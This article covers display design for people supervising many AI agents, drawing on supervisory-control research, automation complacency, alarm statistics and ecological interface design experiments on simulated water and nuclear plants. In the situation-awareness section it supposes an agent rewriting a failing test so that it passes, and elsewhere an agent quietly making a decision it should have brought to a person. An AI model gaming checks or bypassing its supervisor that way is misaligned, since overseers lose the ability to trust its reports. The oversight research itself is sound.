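# Designing displays for human supervision of many AI agents

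## Supervising AI agents through a screen

A supervisory display for AI agents is the screen through which one person follows and directs several AI agents at the same time. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or email. Unlike a chatbot, which waits for a new message after each answer, an agent can work alone for minutes or hours, as OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) describes, calling tools, looking at the results and trying again. Zhu and Cai's review *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes an agent as a model inside a control loop, with an interface to its tools, a record of where the task stands and a set of permissions. Two agents with the same model can therefore differ greatly in the damage they can do, for example if one can edit only a copy of a project and the other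 has the password to a live database.

An agent fleet is a set of agents running at the same time under one person or team. *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory* (Groth, 2026) describes a small fleet run by Oskar Groth, who develops Mac apps. On a normal day, one agent fixed a bug, one built a feature, one worked on the website and one helped with marketing. The agents could not see each other, so Groth carried information between them by hand, for example by copying a bug report from the customer-support conversation into a new coding conversation. Groth also tried to remember which agent was changing which part of the code. In late August 2026, Groth began putting one agent in charge of creating and coordinating the others, and marked each conversation's title with a colour: green for finished work that needed a decision, yellow for an agent that needed input, and red for one that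 was stuck.

Groth has since dropped the marks, but a column of them is about the simplest fleet display possible. A supervisor can glance at it and find the agent that is waiting. The column doesn't show whether the work under a green mark is good, or whether an unmarked agent has been deleting the wrong files for the last hour.

### Supervisory control

Engineers were familiar with this kind of work long before language models existed. In power stations, chemical plants and aircraft, automation does most of the work, while a person sets its goals, monitors it and steps in when needed. Engineers call this supervisory control. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the record of a 2025 expert seminar, includes a talk in which Tim Miller and Liz Sonenberg argued that many of the "new" problems in overseeing AI are not so new.

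The standard account comes from Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Sheridan, in *Automation*, divides the supervisor's job into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. An older version has five steps, with "instructing" in place of programming and no separate step for diagnosis. The five steps fit Groth's working day well enough:

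- Planning is deciding what needs doing and which agent should do it.
- Instructing is writing the task description and setting the permissions.
- Monitoring is following the work and making small corrections.
- Intervening is breaking into the work to stop an agent, undo a change or take over.
- Learning is noticing, say, that agents keep skipping a certain test, and writing the next instruction accordingly.

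These steps repeat at different rates. The supervisor alternates quickly between monitoring and making small corrections, gives new instructions after an intervention less often, and uses lessons to revise plans only at long intervals. A screen that shows only live activity helps with monitoring and small corrections but leaves the supervisor to manage the slower steps from memory.

The supervisor also sees the work only through a computer. A plant operator at least has instruments that measure temperature and pressure independently of the controller, but someone supervising agents often has little beyond the agents' own descriptions of what they did.

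The supervisor needs the screen to provide situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. IEEE's *Situational Awareness* traces the formal definition, with its three parts of perception, comprehension and projection, to a 1995 paper by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley. Suppose an agent has run the same set of tests eleven times in an hour. A supervisor who sees the eleven runs has perceived the situation. Comprehension means understanding that the agent is stuck on a fault it cannot fix. Projection means expecting that the agent may soon rewrite the test so that it passes, in time to stop it. A log of every command can fully support perception without helping the supervisor understand what is going on.

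### Why people are bad at watching automation

*Ironies of Automation*, a short paper about process plants and flight decks by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), sets out the classic difficulty. Bainbridge observed that designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the rest to a human operator. The operator then mostly monitors the automation and takes over when it fails, and automation makes people worse at both.

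Bainbridge cited experiments on vigilance which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to detect rare faults, but someone still has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by correcting for it, until the fault is too large to control.

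Taking over is no easier. A practised operator can bring a plant to a new setting with a few smooth actions, but one who has lost practice may set it swinging back and forth around the target. Operators also forget knowledge of the plant that they don't use. They need to know the current state of the process too, and that takes time to learn. Operators who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but an operator summoned by an alarm doesn't have that time. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so the job takes more skill than normal running. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

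The paper reports no experiment of its own, but later research supports its core argument. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), a review of this research, reports that more automation improves routine performance and often lowers workload, but reduces situation awareness and makes people worse at recovering when the automation fails. How far this applies to software agents is less certain. Unlike an overheating reactor, a coding agent can stop and ask a question, and its changes are often easy to reverse. But a developer who has not written or read the code for a month is in much the same position as Bainbridge's out-of-practice operator.

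Automation complacency is the tendency to check automation less carefully because it has worked well so far. Bainbridge had already observed that operators will not monitor a system effectively after it has run acceptably for a long period. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a work on how people oversee agents, cites a 1993 paper by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh on how complacency affects performance. Automation bias is the related tendency to trust a wrong output because a machine produced it. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which proposes a control layer for agents that operate graphical interfaces, links this bias to agents that are highly but not perfectly competent. The better agents of 2026 fit that description fairly well. A supervisor who stays alert when an agent fails every third task will not stay alert when it fails every three-hundredth.

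Supervision becomes harder as the number of agents grows. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the state in which agents produce more than their overseers can review. Reviewers keep approving work, but they do it by reflex, and they may eventually lose the knowledge they need to review it properly. This can continue for a long time before a serious failure gets through, so the absence of serious failures is weak evidence that anyone is checking the work.

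### Hits, misses and false alarms

If people cannot watch continuously, they need something to alert them. Any warning system, from a smoke detector to a red mark beside an agent's name, has four possible outcomes. A warning is a hit if something is wrong and a false alarm if nothing is. Silence is a miss if something is wrong and a correct silence (usually called a "correct rejection" in textbooks) if nothing is.

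Two rates describe how well a detector works. The hit rate is the share of real problems that set off a warning (hits divided by the total of hits and misses). The false-alarm rate is the share of healthy cases that set off a warning (false alarms divided by the total of false alarms and correct silences). For example, a detector with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5% might monitor 1,000 agent tasks, of which 20 go wrong.

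| | Something is wrong (20 tasks) | Nothing is wrong (980 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 18 hits | 49 false alarms |
| Silence | 2 misses | 931 correct silences |

The person receives 67 warnings, and only 18 of them, about 27%, are real. The detector is decent, but healthy tasks outnumber faulty ones by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces more false alarms than hits. If a lower threshold raises the hit rate to 95% and the false-alarm rate to 10%, the person gains one more hit but has to look into 49 more false alarms. People who meet mostly false alarms learn to dismiss warnings, and may then dismiss real ones too.

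When a detector misses a problem, the screen shows no warning, just as it does when there is no problem. Supervisors therefore can't learn the detector's miss rate from its warnings alone. Someone has to inspect a sample of the tasks that raised no warning.

### How many agents people run

The best figures on current use come from OpenAI, which sells agents and has an interest in showing their growth. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analysed use of Codex, the company's agent for coding and other work, and found that more than 10% of users ran three or more Codex agents at once at some point each week.

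In the week before June 11, 2026, 63.9% of users on personal plans and 67.4% of those on business plans outside OpenAI never had two agents working at the same time, and most of the others peaked at two. Inside OpenAI, only 10.7% of users kept to one agent at a time, and 28.6% reached five or more. On June 11 the median OpenAI employee had agents running for a total of 2.5 hours, while those at the 99th percentile had recently averaged about 71 hours a day, equivalent to about three agents running around the clock. Johnston and colleagues do not consider OpenAI a typical organisation, because its staff know the models well and face no limits on use.

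OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting a workday as eight hours. Before June, total agent runtime was below total human working time. The paper also reports that a growing number of researchers run four or more agents at once.

In late April, Stack Overflow (2026) surveyed 1,100 developers and other professionals about agents, and 68% preferred predictable single-agent setups to complex multi-agent ones.

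These numbers measure how long agents run, not how much they achieve or how well people supervise them. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, calculates that 3.1 agent-workdays equal 24.8 agent-hours per human workday, and notes that OpenAI has not shown a matching rise in research output. About that total could come from three agents running during office hours or one running day and night, which would be very different jobs for a supervisor.

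The counts of simultaneous agents need similar care. Johnston and colleagues record each user's weekly peak and count any overlap of more than 30 seconds, so one minute of overlap in a week is enough to put someone in the top group. OpenAI's count of researchers uses daily peaks and includes subagents, which are agents that other agents start, so a researcher counted as running four agents may have started one and never looked at the other three.

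OpenAI reports that, over the previous six months, humans intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. No runtime statistic can measure how often people failed to intervene when they should have.

### What the screen has to provide

Langer and colleagues define human oversight as monitoring and intervening in AI-supported tasks to reduce risk sufficiently. They argue that effective oversight requires a person who has access to the relevant facts, the power to change the outcome, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. A display can help considerably with the first two but cannot supply the last two. The design problem reduces to three questions.

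Showing everything about each agent's state overwhelms the person supervising, but a single coloured mark hides too much. One approach from industrial plants is ecological interface design, which makes the limits and relations governing the work directly visible.

Before a display can signal anomalies, its designer has to decide what counts as one, how many false alarms a person will tolerate, and what happens when many warnings arrive together.

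An intervention point is a place in the display or workflow where a person can approve, correct, pause, undo or stop an agent's work. Zhu and Cai warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control. The button is of little use if the person doesn't know when to press it or presses it too late, such as after an agent has sent an email.

All three raise the question of how many agents one person can supervise before oversight fails. Robotics researchers use the term fan-out for the number of robots or agents one person can keep usefully at work. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's coding agent, describes ways to run anything from a few parallel sessions to hundreds of agents, and identifies human decision load as the limiting factor. It compares three sessions that ask frequent questions to three colleagues interrupting at once.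 Three quiet sessions are much easier to manage, but an agent may be quiet because it has made a decision it should have brought to a person.

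## DURESS: the laboratory plant behind ecological interface design

Ecological interface design grew out of a concern with faults that nobody had foreseen. From the 1960s, researchers at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark studied how nuclear plants and other industrial systems fail. Kim Vicente, an engineer working in the United States, and Jens Rasmussen, a member of the Risø group, trace the method to the group's reviews of 29 serious nuclear incidents and 100 air accidents (*Ecological Interface Design*, 1992). The reviews showed that people made the critical errors in situations that were new to them and that designers had not anticipated.

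Vicente and Rasmussen decided what a control room should display by starting from the relations that hold while a plant is working properly. In a water tank, for example, the flow in, the flow out and the change in level have to agree, because water doesn't disappear. A leak breaks that relation whether or not a designer anticipated it, and a display that shows the relation gives the operator a chance to notice the break. The usual method was to pick a set of possible accidents and work out what an operator would need to see to diagnose each one, which doesn't help with an accident missing from the set.

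Vicente and Rasmussen (1990), in *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II*, developed this idea using DURESS (Dual Reservoir System Simulation), a computer simulation of a small plant that heats water and supplies it on demand.

### The plant and its ten controls

In DURESS, two separate streams supply cold water to two reservoirs. Each stream has a pump, a main valve and a branch valve for each reservoir, and each reservoir has a heater. The operator therefore has ten controls: six valves, two pumps and two heaters. The operator must keep the first reservoir at 40°C and the second at 20°C, with enough water in each to meet an outflow demand set from outside the plant.

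The controls act with a delay, so an impatient operator can easily overcorrect. Heating an empty reservoir ruins it, and an overfull one spills. Many actions also have side effects. For example, opening a branch valve to the second reservoir may take water away from the first. A designer could prevent this by giving each reservoir its own stream, but then a blocked pump would cut off one reservoir. With shared streams, the operator can supply both reservoirs from whichever stream still works.

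Another side effect comes from physics, and no redesign would remove it. Temperature depends on the amount of heat per litre of water, so adding water changes the temperature. Suppose a reservoir holds 50 litres at 40°C and the operator adds 50 litres at 10°C. The reservoir now holds 100 litres at 25°C, and the operator has to heat it again. Heating the water has no such effect on its volume, so it makes sense to settle the volume before the temperature. In a 1986 experiment on a similar system, most participants discovered this strategy after 12 trials. Vicente and Rasmussen, who cite the experiment, expected people to discover it sooner with a display that showed how temperature depends on volume.

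### Five descriptions of the same plant

The designer starts with a work domain analysis, which describes the plant's purpose, capabilities and limits. It leaves out who runs the plant and in what order they do things. van Paassen, Borst and colleagues (2018), in *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control*, point out that this starting point separates the method from approaches that begin with users or their tasks. A task analysis typically produces one approved sequence of actions for each job. A display built around that sequence may be little help when a pump fails and the operator needs another way to do the job.

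Rasmussen's tool for the analysis is the abstraction hierarchy, which describes one plant at several levels, from its purpose down to its physical parts. Process plants usually need five levels.

| Level | DURESS at this level | How the ecological display shows it | On an ordinary plant diagram? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Meet the demand for water at the right temperatures | Targets for outflow and temperature | Yes |
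| Abstract function | Conservation of mass and energy: what enters, leaves and stays | Balance graphics | No |
| Generalised function | Supplying, storing, heating, cooling and removing water | Bars for flow and heating rates | No |
| Physical function | Pumps, valves and heaters, and their settings | Pointers on scales, on/off labels | Yes |
| Physical form | Where the parts are and what they look like | Layout of the parts and pipes | Yes |

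The ordinary diagram shows whether the plant is meeting its goals and how the operator has set the valves, but not the flows and balances that connect the two.

Asking why moves up a level. The first reservoir has a heater to supply heat. It needs that heat to replace the energy that leaves with the outflow and to warm the cold water coming in, because the water has to stay at 40°C.

Asking how a goal is met moves down the hierarchy. The operator keeps up with a higher demand by making the inflow of mass match the outflow. To do that, the operator supplies more water through stream A, stream B or both, by running a pump and opening valves. A question can therefore have several answers, and one component can also serve several purposes. The feedwater, for example, adds mass to a reservoir and also cools it, so it appears in both the mass balance and the energy balance.

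The effects of a fault spread up the same links. A cracked reservoir disturbs the storage of water, then the balances of mass and energy, and eventually the supply of warm water.

The hierarchy also has a part-whole dimension. At the level of physical function, an operator can treat stream A as one unit or as a pump and three valves. Going from the stream to one of its valves gives a closer view of the same kind of thing, while going from "supplying water" to "pump on" changes the kind of description. Together, the two dimensions form a grid. Someone looking for a fault might begin with the whole plant failing to meet demand and finish with one blocked valve. Vicente and Rasmussen cite studies of electronics troubleshooters, programmers and nuclear operators whose reasoning fits a hierarchy of this kind. In nearly all such studies, people considered general functions before details.

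### Skills, rules and knowledge

The abstraction hierarchy tells the designer what to display. For the question of how to display it, Vicente and Rasmussen turned to Rasmussen's division of human behaviour into three kinds:

- Skill-based behaviour is practised action that needs little conscious thought, such as easing a valve's pointer along its scale while watching the flow change.
- Rule-based behaviour is a familiar response to a familiar cue. If the level is low, open the valve.
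- Knowledge-based behaviour is reasoning from an understanding of how the plant works. Operators need it when no skill or rule fits the situation.

Acting on skills or rules is fast and takes little effort, while reasoning is slow and can produce large errors. The psychologist Egon Brunswik had people judge size either by eye or by arithmetic. More of those who used arithmetic got exactly the right answer, but the spread of their answers was over ten times as wide, because a few were far off. Vicente and Rasmussen wanted displays that let trained operators rely on their eyes as much as possible but still support reasoning when an unfamiliar fault requires it.

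Rules have their own danger, because people can keep applying them after they stop being valid. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators judged how much water was in the reactor's cooling system from the level in one vessel, the pressuriser. This normally worked, but once steam had formed in the system, the level no longer reflected the amount of water, and the operators believed that a vessel filled mostly with steam held plenty of water.

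Ecological interface design has one principle for each kind of behaviour. To support skills, the display should let operators act on it directly, for example by dragging a valve's pointer with a mouse, and its small elements should combine into larger shapes, just as small movements combine into a practised routine. To support rules, each cue should correspond consistently to one of the limits or relations that govern the plant, so that an operator who only reacts to the cue still does what the physics requires. To support reasoning, the display should show the whole abstraction hierarchy, so that operators don't have to keep the plant's structure in their heads.

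An operator using the DURESS display can view the plant at all five levels but can change only the pumps, valves and heaters. The operator cannot, for example, directly raise the energy in a reservoir by a tenth. Vicente and Rasmussen considered adding controls at the higher levels, but concluded that this would require automation that could choose among many combinations of settings and stop a change to one function from disturbing another.

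### A leak, worked through

Conventional control rooms give each sensor its own indicator. To show the problem with this, Vicente and Rasmussen imagined a person tying a pair of shoes by typing commands to two robot arms. The person cannot see the shoes and has only 15 gauges, which give the positions of the laces, the arms and the shoe along three axes. The gauges provide all the data, but a person would struggle to tell from them that a lace had snapped.

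A leak in a reservoir presents a similar problem. The relation that matters is the mass balance:

dV/dt = (W_in − W_out) / ρ

Here V is the volume of water in the reservoir, W_in and W_out are the masses flowing in and out per minute, and ρ is the density of water. A litre of water weighs about a kilogram, so the volume in litres should rise each minute by the inflow minus the outflow in kilograms.

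Suppose the reservoir starts with 40 litres, the inflow is 6 litres a minute, and the outflow to meet demand is 2. The volume should rise by 4 litres a minute and reach 60 litres after five minutes. If it reaches only 50, it has risen by 2 litres a minute, and the other 2 are escaping through a crack.

With separate gauges, the operator sees an inflow of 6, an outflow of 2 and a volume of 50, and none of these readings looks wrong. To find the leak, the operator has to remember the volume five minutes earlier, work out what it should be now and compare that with the gauge, while also looking after a second reservoir. An ordinary diagram of DURESS makes this harder because it doesn't show the inflow, so the operator would have to estimate it from the pump and valve settings.

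Checking the plant's two goals won't reveal the leak either. The reservoir is still supplying the 2 litres a minute demanded, and the temperature can stay at exactly 40°C because each escaping litre takes only its own share of the heat. If the heater was balancing the cooling effect of the inflow before the leak, it still is. The plant will keep meeting both goals until the operator cuts the inflow to what the demand seems to require, and then the reservoir will slowly empty.

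The ecological display draws the mass balance as a shape. The top bar represents the inflow, the bottom bar represents the outflow, and a line joins their ends, with the water level beside them. If the top bar is longer, the shape looks like a funnel being filled, and the level should rise. If the bars are equal, the line is vertical and the level should stay the same. If the bottom bar is longer, the level should fall. The slope of the line represents how quickly the volume should be changing.

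In the example, the top bar is three times as long as the bottom one, so the level should be rising quickly, but it rises at half the expected speed. An operator can see that mismatch without calculating anything. Comparing a slope with a speed takes some practice, though, and a leak of a tenth of a litre a minute would probably go unnoticed. A leak of 6 litres a minute would be hard to miss, because the level would fall by 2 litres a minute beside a funnel that appeared to be filling.

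A broken balance shows that something is wrong but does not identify the cause. The display would look the same if the inflow meter read 6 when the true flow was 4. The operator could check the meter by going down a level. Suppose stream A alone feeds the first reservoir and also sends 3 litres a minute to the second. If the inflow reading of 6 is correct, the stream's main pipe should carry 9. If the main meter reads 9, the inflow meter is probably right and the fault is more likely in the reservoir or its outflow meter. If the main meter reads 7, the inflow meter is probably wrong.

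The display handles temperature in a similar way. The temperature of the water equals its energy divided by the product of its volume, density and specific heat, which is the energy needed to warm a kilogram by one degree. A diagonal line represents this relation, and its slope changes with the volume. A horizontal line runs from the energy level to the diagonal, then drops to a point on the temperature scale. If the temperature drifts and the diagonal has moved, the operator should look at the mass balance. If the diagonal hasn't moved, the trouble is in the energy balance, and the operator can check whether the energy coming in or going out has changed. The display shows the energy from the heater and the feedwater separately, so the operator can trace a wrong temperature to a failing heater in a few glances.

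A computer could do the subtraction in the leak example and raise a warning when the missing flow passed some threshold. Vicente and Rasmussen note that control engineers have designed such automatic systems, while their own approach leaves detection and diagnosis to the operator. A computed warning produces misses and false alarms, and a graphic works only if somebody looks at it. Given the half-hour limit on visual attention that Bainbridge described, operators in a real control room would probably need both.

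### What the experiments found

The first experiment, which Vicente and Rasmussen summarise in their 1992 paper, compared two displays. The physical display showed component settings and the variables the operator had to keep on target. The other display also showed functional information, such as flows and balances, so that it covered the whole abstraction hierarchy. The participants were novices and "theoretical experts", who understood the principles behind the plant. They watched recordings of DURESS and did not control it.

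On some trials the plant worked normally, on others it had one fault, and on random trials its behaviour broke the laws of physics. Participants watched for 25 to 30 seconds, then tried to recall the final value of each variable and diagnose the state of the plant. They had one session to get used to each display, but no feedback and no training in how the plant worked or how to diagnose faults. The experimenters didn't tell them which faults to expect or how common they would be. These conditions were meant to stop people from relying on practised rules, so that the experiment would test reasoning about unfamiliar events.

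Participants diagnosed faults more accurately with the functional information, but mainly if they were experts. A mass-balance graphic is most useful to people who already understand mass balances, and participants had little time to learn in one session without feedback.

People who remembered the functional variables well also tended to diagnose well, while memory for component settings had no significant relation to diagnosis. The correlation does not show which caused the other, since people may remember a flow better once they have realised that it explains the fault. The random trials give some firmer evidence, because participants remembered much less when the plant's behaviour made no physical sense, even though the fuller display looked the same as on the other trials. Vicente and Rasmussen concluded that the display's advantage in memory could not come from its appearance alone.

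This left open whether people without an expert's knowledge would benefit if they had time to practise. *Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance* reports a six-month study on DURESS II, an interactive version of the simulation. One group used an ecological display, and the other used a more traditional one based on a diagram of the plant's pipes and instruments. This time the participants ran the plant themselves, starting it up, adjusting it, shutting it down and dealing with routine and unusual faults. At the end, each group switched to the other group's display.

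Overall, people with the ecological display detected faults faster, diagnosed them more accurately and corrected them sooner. Individuals differed substantially, so the average result is a poor guide to how much any one operator would gain. Borst, Visser and colleagues, who work on aerospace displays at Delft University of Technology, note that earlier six-month studies in process control found gains in students' skill and knowledge but also reported several limitations.

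The six-month result is more relevant to people who supervise automation for a living, because participants practiced at length, actively controlled the plant, and had to correct faults as well as identify them. The short experiment is better evidence about why such displays help, because one display contained everything in the other plus the functional information.

### How far the results reach

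Results from students running a small simulated plant may not carry over to professionals in a control room. DURESS has ten controls, while a power station has thousands of components, a crew, written procedures and an alarm system. Students also face no real consequences if they let a simulated reservoir boil dry. Vicente and Rasmussen acknowledged that the plant was small, but argued that it still had features that make real plants difficult, including delays, side effects, competing goals and the risk of damage, and that it was considerably more complex than most laboratory tasks of the time.

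A small simulation also allows comparisons that a working plant does not. Experimenters can give every participant the same fault, knowing exactly what is wrong and when it began, and change the display while keeping the plant the same. The DURESS studies show that functional information can improve fault diagnosis under these conditions. If it had made no difference, there would be little reason to rebuild a control room around it. Trials with professionals are needed to measure the benefit for experienced operators, who may already have learned to make up for a poor display.

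The studies provide even less evidence about long periods of quiet watching. Participants in the first experiment had to give a diagnosis after a 30-second recording, so they already knew to look for a fault, while a night-shift operator may go months without a serious one. The experiment therefore tested whether people could interpret a display they were already examining, not whether they would notice an unexpected change late in a shift.

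The first experiment also doesn't show that drawing numbers as shapes is better than printing them, because the two displays contained different information. A test of that would give both groups the same flows and balances, as numbers in one display and as graphics in the other. In 1990 Vicente and Rasmussen argued that designers should decide what a display contains by analysis and use experiments to find the best form for it. Analysis can show that nobody can work out the size of a leak without knowing the inflow, but not that a person who has the inflow on the screen will notice the leak. Vicente and Rasmussen acknowledged in 1992 that providing information does not guarantee that operators will attend to it or interpret it correctly.

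A display that appears complete can also mislead. Vicente and Rasmussen describe an experiment where people estimated the likelihood of faults from a diagram that omitted some possible causes. They tended to ignore the missing causes, even when told to consider causes not on the diagram, and technical experts made the same mistake. In another study of managers' decision problems, people who used a deliberately incomplete diagram did worse than people with no diagram at all. An ecological display carries this risk too, because its designer decides in advance which relations to draw, and a fault may make some other property important. In the shoe example, the tension in the lace would have revealed the break, but there was no meter for it.

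DURESS was easy to model because its designers had the equations that governed it. In a real plant, sensors are noisy and models are inexact, so mass and energy balances never add up exactly, even when nothing is wrong. Some important quantities have no sensor. Vicente and Rasmussen accepted that designers cannot build an abstraction hierarchy without knowing the constraints on the system. Those constraints are easier to know for water than for software agents.

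Designers have nevertheless applied the method to many systems other than water tanks. McIlroy and Stanton (2015) reviewed applications across a range of fields and found that these applications used the framework in different ways. *Beyond Ecological Interface Design* (2014) reports that attempts to apply the method outside process control led to several usability concerns and misconceptions.

Some of the difficulty comes from differences in the work. Fault diagnosis was central to the DURESS experiments, but van Paassen and colleagues explain that it is only a limited part of flying. When a component fails, pilots typically reconfigure the aircraft if necessary, manage what still works and find somewhere to land, leaving further diagnosis to mechanics. Pilots must also think on several timescales at once, from the next few seconds of a manoeuvre to the fuel for the rest of the flight, and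 most ecological displays for vehicles have covered only one. One such display overlays the steepest climb the aircraft can sustain on a picture of the terrain ahead, so the pilot can see whether the aircraft will clear a mountain.

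## Ecological displays tested with nuclear operators

The DURESS experiments could not show whether an ecological display helps professionals in a plant of realistic size. Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008) tested this with licensed operators on a full-scale nuclear simulator in *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*. The simulator belongs to the Halden Reactor Project, a research programme in Norway, and reproduces the third unit of the Forsmark plant in Sweden. The reactor boils water into steam, which drives the turbines. A condenser cooled by seawater then turns the steam back into water, and pumps return it to the reactor. The ecological displays covered only the secondary side of the plant, which includes the turbines, condenser and pumps.

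### Six crews and three sets of displays

Six crews came from the real plant, each with a reactor operator and a turbine operator. The turbine operator runs the secondary side, so Lau and colleagues report results for that role only. In effect the study has six participants, each of whom used three sets of displays:

- The traditional displays were screen versions of the plant's original wall panels, with readings placed on a diagram of pipes and equipment.
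- The advanced displays kept those diagrams, but process experts had added small trend graphs and some graphics that combined several readings in one shape.
- The ecological displays came from an analysis of the plant's purposes, functions and parts, and showed relations such as the mass balance. OECD Halden Reactor Project's *Installation of Halden Reactor Project Digital Interface Prototypes* (2013) lists five of them, for the turbines, condenser, seawater system, feedwater system and generator.

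Alarms looked the same in all three conditions, so they could not have caused operators to notice trouble sooner with one set of displays than with another. Operators went back to the traditional displays for the parts of the plant that the ecological displays left out.

The plant's written procedures could resolve the disturbance in three of the six scenarios, but no procedure could in the other three. Lau and colleagues call those three events "unanticipated", meaning that the utility had not prepared for them.

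Every scenario began with a detection phase of five to ten minutes, before the first alarm. The crew then dealt with the problem in a mitigation phase, which usually lasted 30 to 40 minutes. Unlike the participants in the first DURESS experiment, the Halden operators had to notice for themselves that a normally running plant had begun to go wrong. However, they knew they were in an experiment, and watching a plant for ten minutes is much easier than watching it through a night shift.

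The crews trained for six hours on the first day and one hour on the second, then worked through three scenarios on each of the last two days. Every crew used each set of displays twice, once in a scenario with a procedure and once in a scenario without one.

### How experts scored the operators

Before the experiment, process experts worked out the best response to each scenario and divided it into items. Each item listed alternative operator actions, worth 0, 1, 2 or 3 points. An item might give one point for noticing that condenser pressure was slowly rising and three points for also finding out why. During the session, an expert awarded points based on what the operator said and did and how the plant was behaving. The score was the unweighted average across items, so an operator with 3, 3, 2 and 0 points on four items would score 2.

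These scores can rank displays, but they cannot show whether an operator is good enough to run a plant. They also reward agreement with the experts' solution, so an operator who found a different sensible response might lose points. Lau and colleagues cite studies in which live ratings matched simulator logs and video recordings, and raters agreed with each other. These results suggest that the ratings are accurate, but the rater could presumably see which display was in use, and raters who all favored the new display could still agree with each other.

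The operators also rated how difficult each phase was, for example because of time pressure or several disturbances at once. Lau and colleagues used these ratings to adjust the performance scores, so that they could compare problem solving at equal workload. But the advanced and ecological displays both seemed to reduce workload compared with the traditional ones, so the adjustment may have changed or removed part of the difference that would occur in a real plant.

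### One advantage, before the first alarm

Across all scenarios and phases combined, no set of displays was reliably better than the others. The table gives the four tests that involve the displays. F compares the variation due to an effect with the remaining variation, and p is the probability of an F at least that large if there were no effect.

| Question | F | p |
|---|---|---|
| Is one set of displays better overall? | 0.99 | 0.41 |
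| Does the difference depend on whether a procedure applies? | 1.97 | 0.19 |
| Does it depend on the phase? | 8.09 | below 0.01 |
| Does it depend on the combination of the two? | 6.08 | 0.02 |

The combined effect in the last row accounted for 12% of the total variance in the scores. Operators performed markedly better with the ecological displays than with either of the other displays when no procedure applied and no alarm had sounded yet. The differences were negligible in the other combinations.

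Each crew supplied one score for each combination of display, scenario type and phase, so the main finding compares three groups of six scores. With so few scores, a modest benefit in the other conditions could easily have gone undetected, so a negligible difference there doesn't show that the displays were equally good.

The result also did not quite match the theory, which implied that the ecological displays would help with mitigation too, although Lau and colleagues expected the largest benefit in scenarios without a procedure. Lau and colleagues offer two plausible explanations, which the experiment did not test. The first is that once operators have chosen a solution, much of the remaining work is carrying it out, which takes less reasoning. The second is that the designers kept the traditional way of operating the controls, so the ecological displays added nothing new at that stage.

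This matters because the full analysis tested seven effects. If seven independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is about 30%. Here two effects passed the threshold, one by a comfortable margin, so chance isn't the most likely explanation. A second experiment with new crews would still be more useful than further analysis of these 72 scores.

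Process experts had already improved the advanced displays, partly with similar graphics, but these displays still did not match the ecological ones at early detection. This suggests that the analysis contributed something the experts had missed. The experiment can't show whether that was the information itself or the way it was drawn, because the two sets of displays differed in both.

### What the operators understood

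Burns, Jamieson and colleagues reported on situation awareness in the same experiment, first in *Supporting Situation Awareness through Ecological Interface Design* (2007) and then in a 2008 journal article. The 2007 paper found that operators had better situation awareness with the ecological displays than with the traditional ones in events beyond the plant's design basis, which its designers had not planned for and where operators could not rely on procedures. It found no such advantage when procedures were available.

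This agrees with the performance scores on the most important point, since both show a benefit only for events without a procedure. But both measurements came from the same operators in the same sessions, so an unusual crew could have affected both.

Kwok, one of Burns's co-authors, was more cautious in the thesis *Ecological Interface Design for Turbine Secondary Systems in a Nuclear Power Plant* (2007). Kwok used three measures of situation awareness, including open questions and self-ratings, and concluded that operators had "comparable" awareness with the ecological and traditional displays. Both accounts could be right if a benefit in the unfamiliar scenarios disappears in the overall average, as it did for performance. Kwok expected awareness to improve with training and experience. Matching a familiar kind of display after seven hours of training is a respectable start, but no operator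 in this experiment used the new displays long enough to test that prediction.

### Jamieson's petrochemical study

Greg Jamieson, one of the Halden experimenters, had also tried the method in the petrochemical industry. In *Ecological Interface Design for Petrochemical Process Control* (Jamieson, 2007), professional operators monitored for, diagnosed and responded to several types of events in an industrial simulator. The study compared three interfaces: the plant's current displays, an ecological interface based only on analysis of the plant, and one that also included information about the operators' tasks.

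Operators using either ecological interface finished trials faster and took fewer control actions than those using the current displays. Together, these results suggest less trial and error, though fewer actions alone are not necessarily better. Operators whose ecological interface included task information also diagnosed faults better and had higher performance scores.

That last result raises a doubt about the original method, which deliberately starts with the plant and leaves out the sequence of tasks. The method should help with diagnosis, but in this study diagnosis improved when the designers put the tasks back in. Lau and colleagues also recommended combining ecological displays with explicit support for procedures.

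Early detection doesn't necessarily require an ecological display either. Chemical Processing's *ASM Outperforms Traditional Interface* describes a test of a petrochemical interface in the style of the Abnormal Situation Management (ASM) Consortium, an industry group. Operators using it detected an event before the first alarm 48% of the time, against 10% for operators with a traditional interface. Different people used the two interfaces, and the ASM group used a copy of their own plant's interface, so the design may not account for the whole gap. Still, the gap is large and occurs at the same moment that mattered in the Halden study, and nothing in the account depends on an abstraction hierarchy.

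### Three ways to draw an overview

In an old control room with wall panels, an operator could step back and see the whole plant. On a computer screen, the operator sees one part at a time and can lose the overall picture, which the OECD Halden Reactor Project report calls the keyhole effect. An overview display is meant to restore that picture so that the operator can notice when something looks wrong and turn to more detailed screens.

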